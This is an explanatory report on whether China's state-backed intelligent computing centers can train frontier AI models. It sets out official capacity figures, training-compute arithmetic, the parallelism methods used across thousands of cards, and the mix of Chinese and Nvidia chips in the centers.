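# Can China's state-backed intelligent computing centers train frontier AI models?

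## What are China's hub and local intelligent computing centers?

An intelligent computing center (*zhisuan zhongxin* in Chinese) is a data center equipped mainly with chips for artificial intelligence. China has hundreds of them. Many are in eight regions that the central government chose for concentrated data-center building, where both state telecom carriers and private cloud companies build. Others belong to cities, counties and provinces, which built many in 2023 and 2024. Many of those reportedly sat idle soon afterwards. Chinese officials rank the country's AI computing capacity second in the world. It is harder to say how much of that capacity could be used to train a frontier model, in a run about as large as the world's largest, because the national total combines many kinds of chips in many places under many owners.

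### What the centers do and how officials measure them

In the glossary of its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) defines an intelligent computing center as a facility that combines ordinary processors with AI accelerators on a large scale and supplies the computing, data and algorithms for developing, training and running AI models. MIIT's national figure for "computing power" combines these centers with two other types, general-purpose data centers and supercomputing centers. Only the part called "intelligent computing power" is AI capacity.

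AI chips are mostly used for pre-training, fine-tuning and inference. In pre-training, a model learns from a vast body of text or other data, typically by predicting what comes next, and thousands of chips have to exchange intermediate results continually for weeks or months. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as a hospital's records or a factory's manuals, and often needs only a small fraction of the chips. Inference is running a trained model to answer its users. A single request uses few chips, so an operator can spread inference over many sites.

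Chinese sources count AI accelerators in cards. Since one card can be several times as fast as another, officials prefer to measure capacity by total speed, in PFLOPS (a thousand trillion calculations a second) or EFLOPS (a thousand PFLOPS). Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, has a peak speed of about 1 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision, so 1 EFLOPS equals the peak speed of roughly a thousand H100s.

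Precision is the number of binary digits, or bits, that a chip uses for each number. It greatly affects computing totals because chips process shorter numbers much faster. In November 2026 the LineShine machine in Shenzhen again led the world ranking of supercomputers, at 2.2 EFLOPS. China's intelligent computing capacity stood at 2,592 EFLOPS, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world*. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the ranking uses measured speed at 64 bits, while the national total adds up peak speeds at the low precision used for AI work.

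### The eight hubs and who builds in them

The national program "Eastern Data, Western Computing" exists because demand for computing is greatest in the coastal east, while power and land are cheap in the west. Global Times reported that a manager at China Mobile, one of the three state telecom carriers, put the full electricity price for computing centers at about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia, against 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and in the Yangtze delta. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), an analysis for an Estonian think tank, traces the program to a 2020 document of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body. It describes the program as a network for moving data across the country, the fourth of its kind after those the government built for water, electricity and gas. The program began on 17 February 2022 with eight hubs and, inside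 them, ten zones for large-scale building.

These zones are officially called "data center clusters", and each is a district with many buildings and many owners. Engineers, however, use "cluster" to mean a group of accelerator cards joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one training run. A hub zone may contain several such clusters or none.

*视频丨算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (2026), from the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, describes an intended division of labor in which urgent jobs go to the east and slow ones to the west. Zhangjiakou, close to Beijing, keeps the one-way delay within 2 milliseconds. Shaoguan, in the south, processes data from Hong Kong and Macau and returns the results. In the west, the Horinger zone in Inner Mongolia gets over 85 percent of its electricity from green sources, and Qingyang in Gansu is assigned to train large models, mainly on domestic chips. Because the survey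 is promotional, it is better evidence for the plan than for its results.

The table below lists the hubs and some of the investors that Hanso names for each. The investments cover all types of data centers.

| Hub | Building zones | State-owned investors | Private investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | China Telecom, China Unicom | Alibaba |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom | Huawei, ByteDance |
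| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | China Telecom, China Unicom | Baidu, ByteDance |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | China Mobile, China Telecom | CloudWalk |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | The three carriers, three state banks | Huawei |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | China Mobile, China Telecom, state banks | Huawei, Tencent, NetEase |
| Gansu | Qingyang | China Mobile | None listed |
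| Ningxia | Zhongwei | None listed | Tencent, Baidu, Amazon Web Services |

Chinese analysts cited by Hanso regard the state-owned companies as the leading stakeholders, since the carriers provide most of the data centers and nearly all of the network. But a hub is a place with no single owner, and it can contain both state-backed and private centers, as Inner Mongolia does. In May 2026 the region had 297,000 PFLOPS of intelligent capacity, about one-seventh of the national total, according to official data in Global Times. China Mobile runs a large state-backed computing center there. In August the private green-technology company Envision Group opened an AI campus at Ulanqab, also in the region, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. The article doesn't say whether officials will count the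 campus in the hub's total. If they do, it will raise that total without adding state-backed capacity.

State bodies also build outside the hubs. Xinjiang was not among the eight hub regions of 2022, yet Hanso found that the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organization that governs towns and runs companies, had 37 data centers in 2025 and ten more under construction. One project, in the small border city of Shuanghe, has a budget of 2.3 billion yuan and a planned speed of 5,000 PFLOPS, which is about the theoretical speed of 5,000 H100s if the figure is at 16-bit precision. The hubs' share of capacity is therefore not a measure of the state's share, because hub totals can include private centers and leave out state-backed centers elsewhere.

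### The 2023 plan and the local building wave

MIIT and five other central bodies, among them the central bank and the agency that supervises state-owned companies, issued the action plan in October 2023. They set yearly targets:

| Target | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power (EFLOPS) | 220 | 260 | 300 |
| Share of intelligent computing (%) | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Intelligent computing centers | 30 | 40 | 50 |

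The targets for 2025 imply about 105 EFLOPS of intelligent capacity. China reported several times as much by the middle of that year, but the comparison is unreliable because the target's precision is unclear. Hanso gives the 300 EFLOPS target at 32-bit precision, but the plan's glossary doesn't mention precision. Hanso's regional figures also mix precisions, with Zhangjiakou's total at 32 bits and Ningxia's at 16. The number of centers is uncertain too. Hanso, drawing on a state television documentary, counts 60 intelligent computing centers in 2023, twice the target for that year, so either builders were far ahead of the plan or the planners used a narrower definition.

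In the plan, MIIT asked local governments to write their own implementation plans, support important projects with financing, and offer affordable computing to small companies and research institutes. It prioritized the western hubs and places with an established AI industry for new intelligent computing centers. Officials were to examine new projects more closely in regions where equipment filled less than half of the racks.

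A local center usually belongs to a company owned by the city, county or province, and the local government supplies or guarantees much of the money. Construction of local and private centers surged at the same time. *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, a commentary in the Shanghai-based magazine Sixth Tone, dates the start of the boom to March 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. A month later, companies were racing to stockpile AI chips and build data centers for them. The hub program's large budgets also attracted speculators who hoped to profit from their own data centers.

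Developers announced over 500 new data-center projects at the height of the boom, from late 2023 to early 2024, according to a commentary in Sixth Tone. The commentary gives no source for the figure, which covers all types of data centers, including intelligent computing centers. The figure is fair evidence of enthusiasm at the time, but it only weakly indicates how much capacity followed, because an announced project may never become a working center.

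Spending figures vary just as widely, depending on what they include. The planning commission estimated that the hub program would cost up to 400 billion yuan overall, according to the same commentary. Hanso cites figures from the head of the National Data Administration showing that direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024, or more than 200 billion including related spending. These figures don't cover the local centers outside the hubs.

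### The official totals

Official totals kept growing despite reports of idle centers. Xinhua's *China's "digital valley" reports computing power surge in 2025* (2026) reported that Guizhou, one of the earliest hubs to develop, nearly tripled its computing power in 2025 to more than 150 EFLOPS. Over 90 percent of this was intelligent computing, and the province had 50 data centers built or under construction.

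Two agencies publish national totals for intelligent computing. One of them, MIIT, counted 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025 (People's Daily Online, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*) and 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). By the end of June 2026 the total was 2,185 EFLOPS, reported as a rise of 177 percent on the year (Lin and Zhang, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026), which is consistent with the June 2025 figure. MIIT's newest count is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, more than triple the total fifteen months earlier. If MIIT counts at 16-bit precision, that equals about 2.6 million H100s on paper.

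The other count comes from the National Data Administration, which the government set up in 2023 to coordinate data infrastructure. Its head put the total at 780 EFLOPS (780,000 PFLOPS) in August 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) summarizes an official report that gives a total of 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025. The figures 788, 1,590, 1,882 and 2,185 are therefore not a single series, because the 1,590 is the administration's and the rest are MIIT's.

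The figure from the administration's side for the end of June 2026 is 2,400 EFLOPS. It comes from Hu Jianbo, who heads a national research institute for data development, as reported by Internet Info Agency (2026), a minor outlet. Two other figures support it. Hu put the growth since the end of 2025 at 50.9 percent, which matches the increase from 1,590 to 2,400 EFLOPS. For the news agency Xinhua, 高 and 向 (2026) reported in *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* that an official of the administration gave 2,450 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision for the end of July.

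In mid-2026, the administration's count was 215 EFLOPS higher than MIIT's, a gap of about a tenth of MIIT's total. The two counts had nearly agreed in the summer of 2025, and the announcements don't explain why they diverged. A difference in precision is an unlikely cause, because totals at 16 and 32 bits would differ several-fold. The administration may count centers earlier than MIIT does, for instance at installation rather than at the start of service. MIIT's total grew by about 100 EFLOPS a month in spring 2026, so counting centers two months earlier would account for the gap. The administration may also include smaller centers. These explanations are guesses, and both agencies may also rely on incomplete reports. The administration's national monitoring platform covered 1,450 of the 2,450 EFLOPS in July, or 59 percent, so the rest must come from another source.

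A forecast by the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur provides a rough outside check on the administration's total for the end of 2025. Global Times reported that they expected 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, a rise of 87.9 percent, which implies about 1,370 EFLOPS for 2025. That is about 14 percent below the administration's total, so the two figures have the same order of magnitude. However, Inspur sells the servers in question and has an interest in large forecasts.

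A still larger total, 3.1 million PFLOPS (3,100 EFLOPS), has circulated since November 2026. 界面新闻's *我国算力总规模已达到310万PFLOPS，位居世界第二* (2026) relayed it from the National Data Administration without a date for the data. The total covers computing power of every type. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* reports it alongside MIIT's 2,592 EFLOPS for intelligent computing, which would put AI capacity at about 84 percent of the total. The 2023 plan had aimed for 35 percent by 2025. Part of the difference is real growth in AI chips, but measuring performance at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision would also raise their share, because AI chips gain far more speed from the lower precision than ordinary processors do.

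All the figures for the hubs' share of the total come from the administration's side. According to figures in Xinhua, the eight hubs held 620 of the 780 EFLOPS in August 2025, about 79 percent. Hu gave a share of nearly 90 percent at the end of June 2026. The official figure a month later was over 85 percent, but it covered the eight hubs and three new zones for the joint development of computing and electricity. The lower share for a wider area looks odd, although both figures would fit a true value of, say, 88 percent. The hubs also include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chongqing, where much of China's computing would be located under any policy. None of these announcements breaks down the capacity by owner, so there is no official total for state-backed capacity.

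A total in EFLOPS also doesn't indicate how many cards are at one site. MIIT counted 52 facilities with more than 10,000 cards each at the end of June 2026, according to CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026). The administration had counted 42 large intelligent computing clusters at the end of 2025. MIIT has set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030 and plans clusters of up to 100,000 cards for the most demanding projects, according to Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026).

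## What does a frontier training run require of a computing center?

A large pre-training run needs thousands of cards in one cluster mainly because it involves so much arithmetic. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text: two to make the model's prediction and four to work out how to change the parameter. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. By that rule, pre-training took about 9.7 trillion trillion (9.7 × 10²⁴) operations.

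A single H100 working at 30 percent of its peak speed would need about a thousand years to finish the training run. Ten thousand H100s working together would need a little over five weeks. A hundred unconnected centers with a hundred H100s each would add the same amount to an official total of computing capacity, but each would need about ten years to finish the run alone.

### How developers split a run across cards

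Memory is another reason to use many cards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only a small part of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token, but storing all of them at 16 bits each takes 3.2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 40 80-gigabyte H100s. Training needs several times more memory for intermediate results and the records that guide each update. Developers therefore have to divide the model as well as the data across cards.

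*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained models on more than 10,000 Nvidia cards. The cards are now old, but the paper explains the methods in detail. In data parallelism, many copies of the model each process a different share of the text, and the cards combine the results at the end of every step so that all copies make the same update. In pipeline parallelism, each card holds some of the model's layers, which are the successive stages of its calculation, and passes its results to the card with the next layers. Later cards sit idle until the first results reach them, so developers split each batch of text into small pieces to shorten the wait.

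Tensor parallelism splits a single calculation within a layer among several cards, which then combine their partial results. This requires so much communication that Jiang and colleagues prefer to keep it within one server. In one of their tests, each copy of a 175-billion-parameter model occupied 64 cards, arranged as eight pipeline stages of eight cards each, so the full cluster of 12,288 cards held 192 copies.

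Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4, in which most parameters belong to separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Developers place the experts on different cards, so each token's data has to travel to the cards that hold its experts and back. The destinations change from token to token. DeepSeek-AI wrote software that carries out these transfers while the cards compute, to reduce wasted time. The company also removed an earlier limit on how many servers one token's data may go to, which makes the network between servers more important.

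All of these methods require the cards to exchange data at every step. In each step, the model makes predictions for a batch of text, the cards calculate how every parameter should change to reduce the errors, and the copies of the model average those changes before applying them. Without this averaging, the copies would diverge, and the run would produce many different, less well-trained models. In ByteDance's test with 12,288 cards, each step processed 6,144 passages of 2,048 tokens and took 6.34 seconds. At that batch size, training on 300 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro used, takes about 24,000 steps.

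These exchanges also limit how much extra cards help. Developers can't keep enlarging the batch, because beyond some size the model learns less well from it. With the batch fixed, adding cards leaves each one less arithmetic to do between exchanges. When Jiang and colleagues quadrupled the number of cards from 3,072 to 12,288, training became 3.7 times as fast. That good result took a lot of engineering, including a custom network layout and new software to control congestion.

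### Why one failed card can stop a run

Because every step needs results from every card, one faulty card can stall the whole cluster. Jiang and colleagues describe how a faulty card stops in the middle of an exchange, which stalls the cards that need its data, then the cards that need data from those, until the entire run halts with many timeout messages that hide the original fault.

At this scale, faults are routine. If each card failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 cards would have a failure about every four hours. During one weeks-long ByteDance run, the system had to repair and restart the training more than 100 times.

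ByteDance automated the recovery. A small program on each server sends regular status signals to a central controller. If a signal shows an error or fails to arrive, the controller suspends the run and has all servers test themselves. It then replaces the faulty servers with healthy spares and resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. The work done since that checkpoint is lost. Saving more often reduces this loss, but saving and reloading checkpoints put a heavy load on the storage system.

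Slow machines also delay training, and they are harder to find than failed ones because they produce no error. ByteDance found that about 0.5 percent of its machines ran substantially slower than the rest and held back the whole run. Standard tests of single cards had not revealed them. Repeated runs reached the same speed only after engineers excluded these machines.

A center for large training runs therefore needs spare servers, fast storage and experienced engineers as well as cards. The start-up software also matters. With the standard version, connecting 2,048 cards at the start of a run took 1,047 seconds, so a hundred restarts would have taken 29 hours. ByteDance cut the connection time to less than 30 seconds on more than 10,000 cards. An operator who rents out cards in small groups may never have had to solve such problems.

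### Utilization and training time

Engineers measure the efficiency of a run by its model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the cluster's peak speed that goes into the useful arithmetic of training. Time that cards spend on exchanges, on loading data or on standing idle lowers it. With the MFU, one can estimate how long a run takes:

**Training time = total operations / (peak speed × MFU)**

ByteDance's test provides a check on the formula. With 12,288 cards and an MFU of 55.2 percent, the cluster did about 2.17 EFLOPS of useful work. At six operations per parameter per token, training 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes 3.15 × 10²³ operations, which the formula converts to 1.7 days. Jiang and colleagues give 1.75 days, based on the measured speed. Long interruptions would add to this time.

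Estimates of typical MFU vary. In *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) surveyed industry practice and found that 40 to 50 percent is considered fairly good and that some operators exceed 50 percent under particular conditions. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on Nvidia's H800, which has the peak speed of an H100 but slower memory and links. MFU also depends on the training software. On ByteDance's 12,288 cards, the leading open-source software of the time reached 41.2 percent, while the company's own reached 55.2 percent.

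The table below uses 30 percent, which is cautious for a well-run cluster and perhaps generous for a new one. The smallest training run in the table is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, which is included only as a reference point. The largest is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

| Run | Operations | 0.1 EFLOPS | 1 EFLOPS | 10 EFLOPS | 100 EFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 years | 127 days | 13 days | 1.3 days |
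| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 10 years | 1 year | 37 days | 3.7 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 528 years | 53 years | 5.3 years | 193 days |

These times scale inversely with the MFU, so they would double at 15 percent. They are also based on 16-bit arithmetic, but some developers train partly at 8 bits, where chips are faster. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak at 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 1,513 trillion at 8 bits. The 8-bit speed would shorten a run by about a third if the MFU stayed the same.

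If the table shows a run taking several years, the cluster can't do it in practice. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer who started later, with better ones, would finish first. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, uses such trends to estimate the longest run worth doing. Training runs have grown longer since 2018, which accounts for about a third of the growth in their size. If that trend ends, perhaps around 2027, developers will have to add chips faster or spread runs over more clusters to keep runs growing as fast.

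A very large Chinese site could reach the level in the 100-EFLOPS column. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in the Inner Mongolian hub holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or about 80 EFLOPS, but does not show whether the site's cards form a single cluster.

### Testing CAICT's tiers

CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, recommends high-end, EFLOPS-scale clusters of 10,000 cards for pre-training base models with 100 billion parameters or more. It considers small and medium-sized centers of about 100 PFLOPS (0.1 EFLOPS) sufficient for inference and for training or fine-tuning models with tens of billions of parameters or fewer.

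The upper tier covers a wide range of speeds because some cards are much faster than others. Ten thousand H100s have a peak speed of about 10 EFLOPS, whereas ByteDance's 12,288 older cards had about 3.9. At 1 EFLOPS, training DeepSeek-V3 would take about four months and DeepSeek-V4-Pro a full year, which is too long for a company whose competitors release new models every few months. A speed of 10 EFLOPS would be comfortably fast enough for both, but Grok 4 would still take over five years. CAICT's upper tier therefore reasonably describes the entry level for large-model training, but it is far below the world frontier. It will also become outdated quickly, since CAICT says the training needs of leading models grow 4.1-fold each year.

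A model's total number of parameters is a poor guide to the size of its training run. The amount of computation depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token and how much text it is trained on, while the total number of parameters mainly determines how much memory the cluster needs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller counterpart of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 284 billion parameters, which puts it in the upper tier, but it uses only 13 billion of them for each token. Its pre-training on 32 trillion tokens took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of what the larger model needed and less than DeepSeek-V3.

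CAICT's lower tier is more realistic. A company might fine-tune a model with 10 billion parameters on a billion tokens of its own documents, equivalent to several thousand books. This would take 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about half an hour at 100 PFLOPS and 30 percent MFU. Training the same model from scratch on a trillion tokens would take only 23 days. But a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than five months to train on the same amount of text, so centers of this size are suited to pre-training only the smaller models in the class.

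CAICT also says that 90 percent of training scenarios consist of fine-tuning or training industry models of this kind. This appears to be a share of uses, not of computing, since CAICT says in the same report that pre-training accounts for 90 to 99 percent of the computing in large-model training. Both can be true if most customers have small jobs and a few developers do nearly all of the computing. A region could then serve most of its customers with small centers and still have nothing that a leading developer could use for pre-training.

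### Three bars for a training center

Whether a center can "train large models" depends on which models are meant. The table below lists three thresholds and the peak speed a single cluster would need to finish a training run at each one in 100 days, at 30 percent model FLOPs utilization (MFU).

| Bar | Operations | Peak speed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| World frontier | 5 × 10²⁶ or more | 190 EFLOPS or more |
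| Competitive Chinese model | 3 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 to 14 EFLOPS |
| Industry model | Up to about 6 × 10²² | Up to about 0.02 EFLOPS |

The value for the world frontier is a minimum. *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, published by the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2025, cited Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, then the largest model. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named it as the largest known training run, but developers often keep the size of their runs secret, so larger ones may have taken place. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. One more year at that pace would bring the frontier to 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take a 100-EFLOPS cluster more than two and a half years.

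American sites are already large enough for training runs well above Grok 4's. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If all of it were used for one run at 30 percent MFU, it could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about four weeks. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-size runs each month by the end of 2027. Using Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute, that is nearly ten Grok 4 runs a month.

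The range for a competitive Chinese model starts with DeepSeek-V3. The upper end comes from Epoch AI's list of models from about mid-2025, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations for Huawei's Pangu Ultra, 2.5 × 10²⁵ for ByteDance's Doubao-pro and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for GLM-4-Plus from the Beijing company Zhipu (Z.ai). The GLM-4-Plus figure is the least certain because Epoch AI inferred it from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

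For years, Chinese developers have had much less computing power than the American leaders. According to Epoch AI's data from January 2025, the training compute of the largest Chinese models had grown 2.9-fold a year since late 2021, compared with 4.8-fold for models from elsewhere. At that rate, China would have needed about two years to reach the level others had already reached. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

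A smaller run doesn't necessarily produce a much weaker model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a fiftieth of Grok 4's estimated operations in pre-training, yet its developer, DeepSeek-AI, puts it only three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. The compute comparison leaves out training after pre-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller competitors such as GPT-5, although it learned from more data in pre-training than any earlier model. The bars therefore measure what a computing center can do and are only a loose guide to the quality of the resulting model.

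Training runs at these two scales differ as much in cost as in the time they take. Denain and Wu assume an H800 costs $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. At 30 percent MFU, pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on these chips would cost about $14 million to $27 million, and a run the size of Grok 4's would cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion.

A developer needs far more computing than the final training run takes. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai in roughly the following year. The rest went to running experiments, generating synthetic training data and training models the companies never released. Much of this work consists of smaller jobs that can run on separate clusters. A company may therefore need one large cluster for a few months and several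 smaller ones all year.

Training an industry model requires much less computing power. The value in the table is for training a model with 10 billion parameters from scratch on a trillion tokens, which 23 H100s could do in 100 days. Most hospitals or manufacturers would start from an existing model and need only a small part of that computing power. A large cluster offers them little advantage over a small one, and a center's prices, software and support probably matter more.

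## Which chips do the centers contain?

At 30 percent model FLOPs utilization, 10,000 Nvidia H100s could pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a little over five weeks. The same number of Huawei Ascend 910Cs would need about seven weeks, and the same number of Nvidia H20s would need more than eight months. The H20 is a slow chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls. China has all three chips, along with cards from about ten smaller Chinese makers.

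Official capacity totals don't distinguish between chip models, so researchers have to infer the mix from sales figures, customs records and news reports about individual sites. The mix is clearer for the country as a whole than for any one group of centers.

### Speed, memory and bandwidth

A card's usefulness depends largely on its peak speed, memory size and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the memory and the part of the chip that calculates. The table gives speed in TFLOPS (trillions of calculations a second); 1,000 TFLOPS make one PFLOPS.

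| Chip | Maker | Peak speed at 16 bits (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910A | Huawei | 256 | 32 | 1.3 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 376 | 32 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 752 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei | about 500 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei | about 500 | 144 | 4.0 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 312 | 40 or 80 | 1.5 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 148 | 96 | 4.0 |
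| H100 | Nvidia | 989 | 80 or 96 | 3.3 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 989 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2,250 | 192 | 8.0 |

Most of these figures come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The H20 and H200 figures are Nvidia's specifications. The memory and bandwidth figures for the two Ascend 950 versions come from Epoch AI, and their 16-bit speed is estimated as half the 8-bit speed Epoch AI reports.

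Peak computing speed matters most for training. A card processes thousands of tokens together, so it uses each parameter it fetches from memory in thousands of calculations, and the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. The speed of the links between cards also matters. Nvidia slowed these links in the A800 and H800, its versions of the A100 and H100 for China, to comply with the US export rules of October 2022.

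Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, as training does. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and the card has to fetch the model's parameters again for every token. At 16 bits each, 30 billion parameters fill 60 gigabytes. An H100 takes about 18 milliseconds to fetch them and less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token. An H20 fetches them in 15 milliseconds, so it can answer a single user faster than an H100 even though its peak arithmetic speed is less than a sixth as high. Operators process many users' requests together so that they can all share one fetch, which makes arithmetic speed more important.

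Huawei designed one version of its newest chip, the 950PR, for prefill and the other, the 950DT, for decode. Epoch AI believes the 950PR uses a cheaper, slower type of memory, which does little harm in prefill. Huawei keeps its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, for the 950DT.

On paper, the Ascend 950 is slower for training than the older 910C. Its 8-bit speed is about half that of an H100, while the 910C reaches about three-quarters. Manufacturing is probably the reason. According to Epoch AI, Taiwan's TSMC reportedly made many of the processors in the 910C, whereas Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. SMIC's less mature process leaves more defects, and a large piece of silicon is more likely to contain one, so Huawei made the pieces smaller.

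Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar. A center with a limited budget therefore loses less by choosing the 950DT for decode than for training.

### What China has bought and made

The most detailed public count is *How Much Compute Does China Have?* from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. It adds up legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production, and takes many of its figures from Epoch AI and company reports. Its counts end at different dates between mid-2025 and early 2026.

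| Source of chips | Estimated number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD (two models) | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | no comparable count | 452,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 71,000 |
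| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 |
| Kunlun (Baidu) | 200,000 | 26,000 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 195,000 | 37,000 |

These figures add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. Chinese-made chips account for half of the total, and Huawei's alone for nearly two-fifths. The H20 is the most common model in the table, but all 1.5 million H20s have less combined peak speed than half a million 910Cs would. Cards from the smaller Chinese makers are also slow. On average, a Cambricon card counts as about a quarter of an H100 and a Kunlun card as about an eighth.

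The estimate is rough. The 90 percent range is about 194,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents for smuggled chips and 560,000 to 1.1 million for domestic chips. ChinaTalk doesn't deduct worn-out chips, and its list omits consumer graphics cards, which some centers may also use.

The year a center bought its cards is a clue to their type. Buyers in China could get the A100 legally until October 2022, the A800 and H800 for about a year after that, and the H20 until April 2025. Huawei began producing the 910B and 910C in quantity in 2024. A local center that bought foreign cards legally in 2023 therefore probably has A800s or H800s, while one equipped in 2024 is more likely to have H20s or Huawei cards. Smuggled H100s and H200s became common in 2024, and the faster B200 followed in 2025.

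Ownership is harder to trace. Epoch AI's ownership data put all Chinese buyers in one category, and its *AI Chip Owners* warns that this category doesn't mean government ownership. Reports about individual sites suggest that state-backed centers rely on domestic chips more than private ones do. Pan's *Tech war* (South China Morning Post, October 2024) described a China Mobile center in Harbin with 18,000 domestic cards. If these are 910Bs, the center's peak speed is about 6.8 EFLOPS, within the range for training a competitive Chinese model. Officials in Jixi, a city in the same province, signed a 14 billion yuan deal for a center with only Chinese suppliers, including Enflame and the server maker Sugon.

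Leading private developers have used mostly Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. They also reported that ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei is the main exception among private owners. Its Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia uses 910Bs and 910Cs, according to Epoch AI. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the site's 81,000 H100-equivalents would take about 105,000 cards if all were 910Cs, or 240,000 if all were 910Bs.

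### The rules on domestic chips

Outsiders know about China's domestic-chip rules mostly through journalists and analysts. Pan reported in 2024 that many government-backed projects had received tacit orders to favor domestic processors and memory. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told him that government-built centers often had to use domestic hardware and software together. Customers who wanted to train or use foreign models had to find Nvidia cards elsewhere, because domestic cards worked only with certain models.

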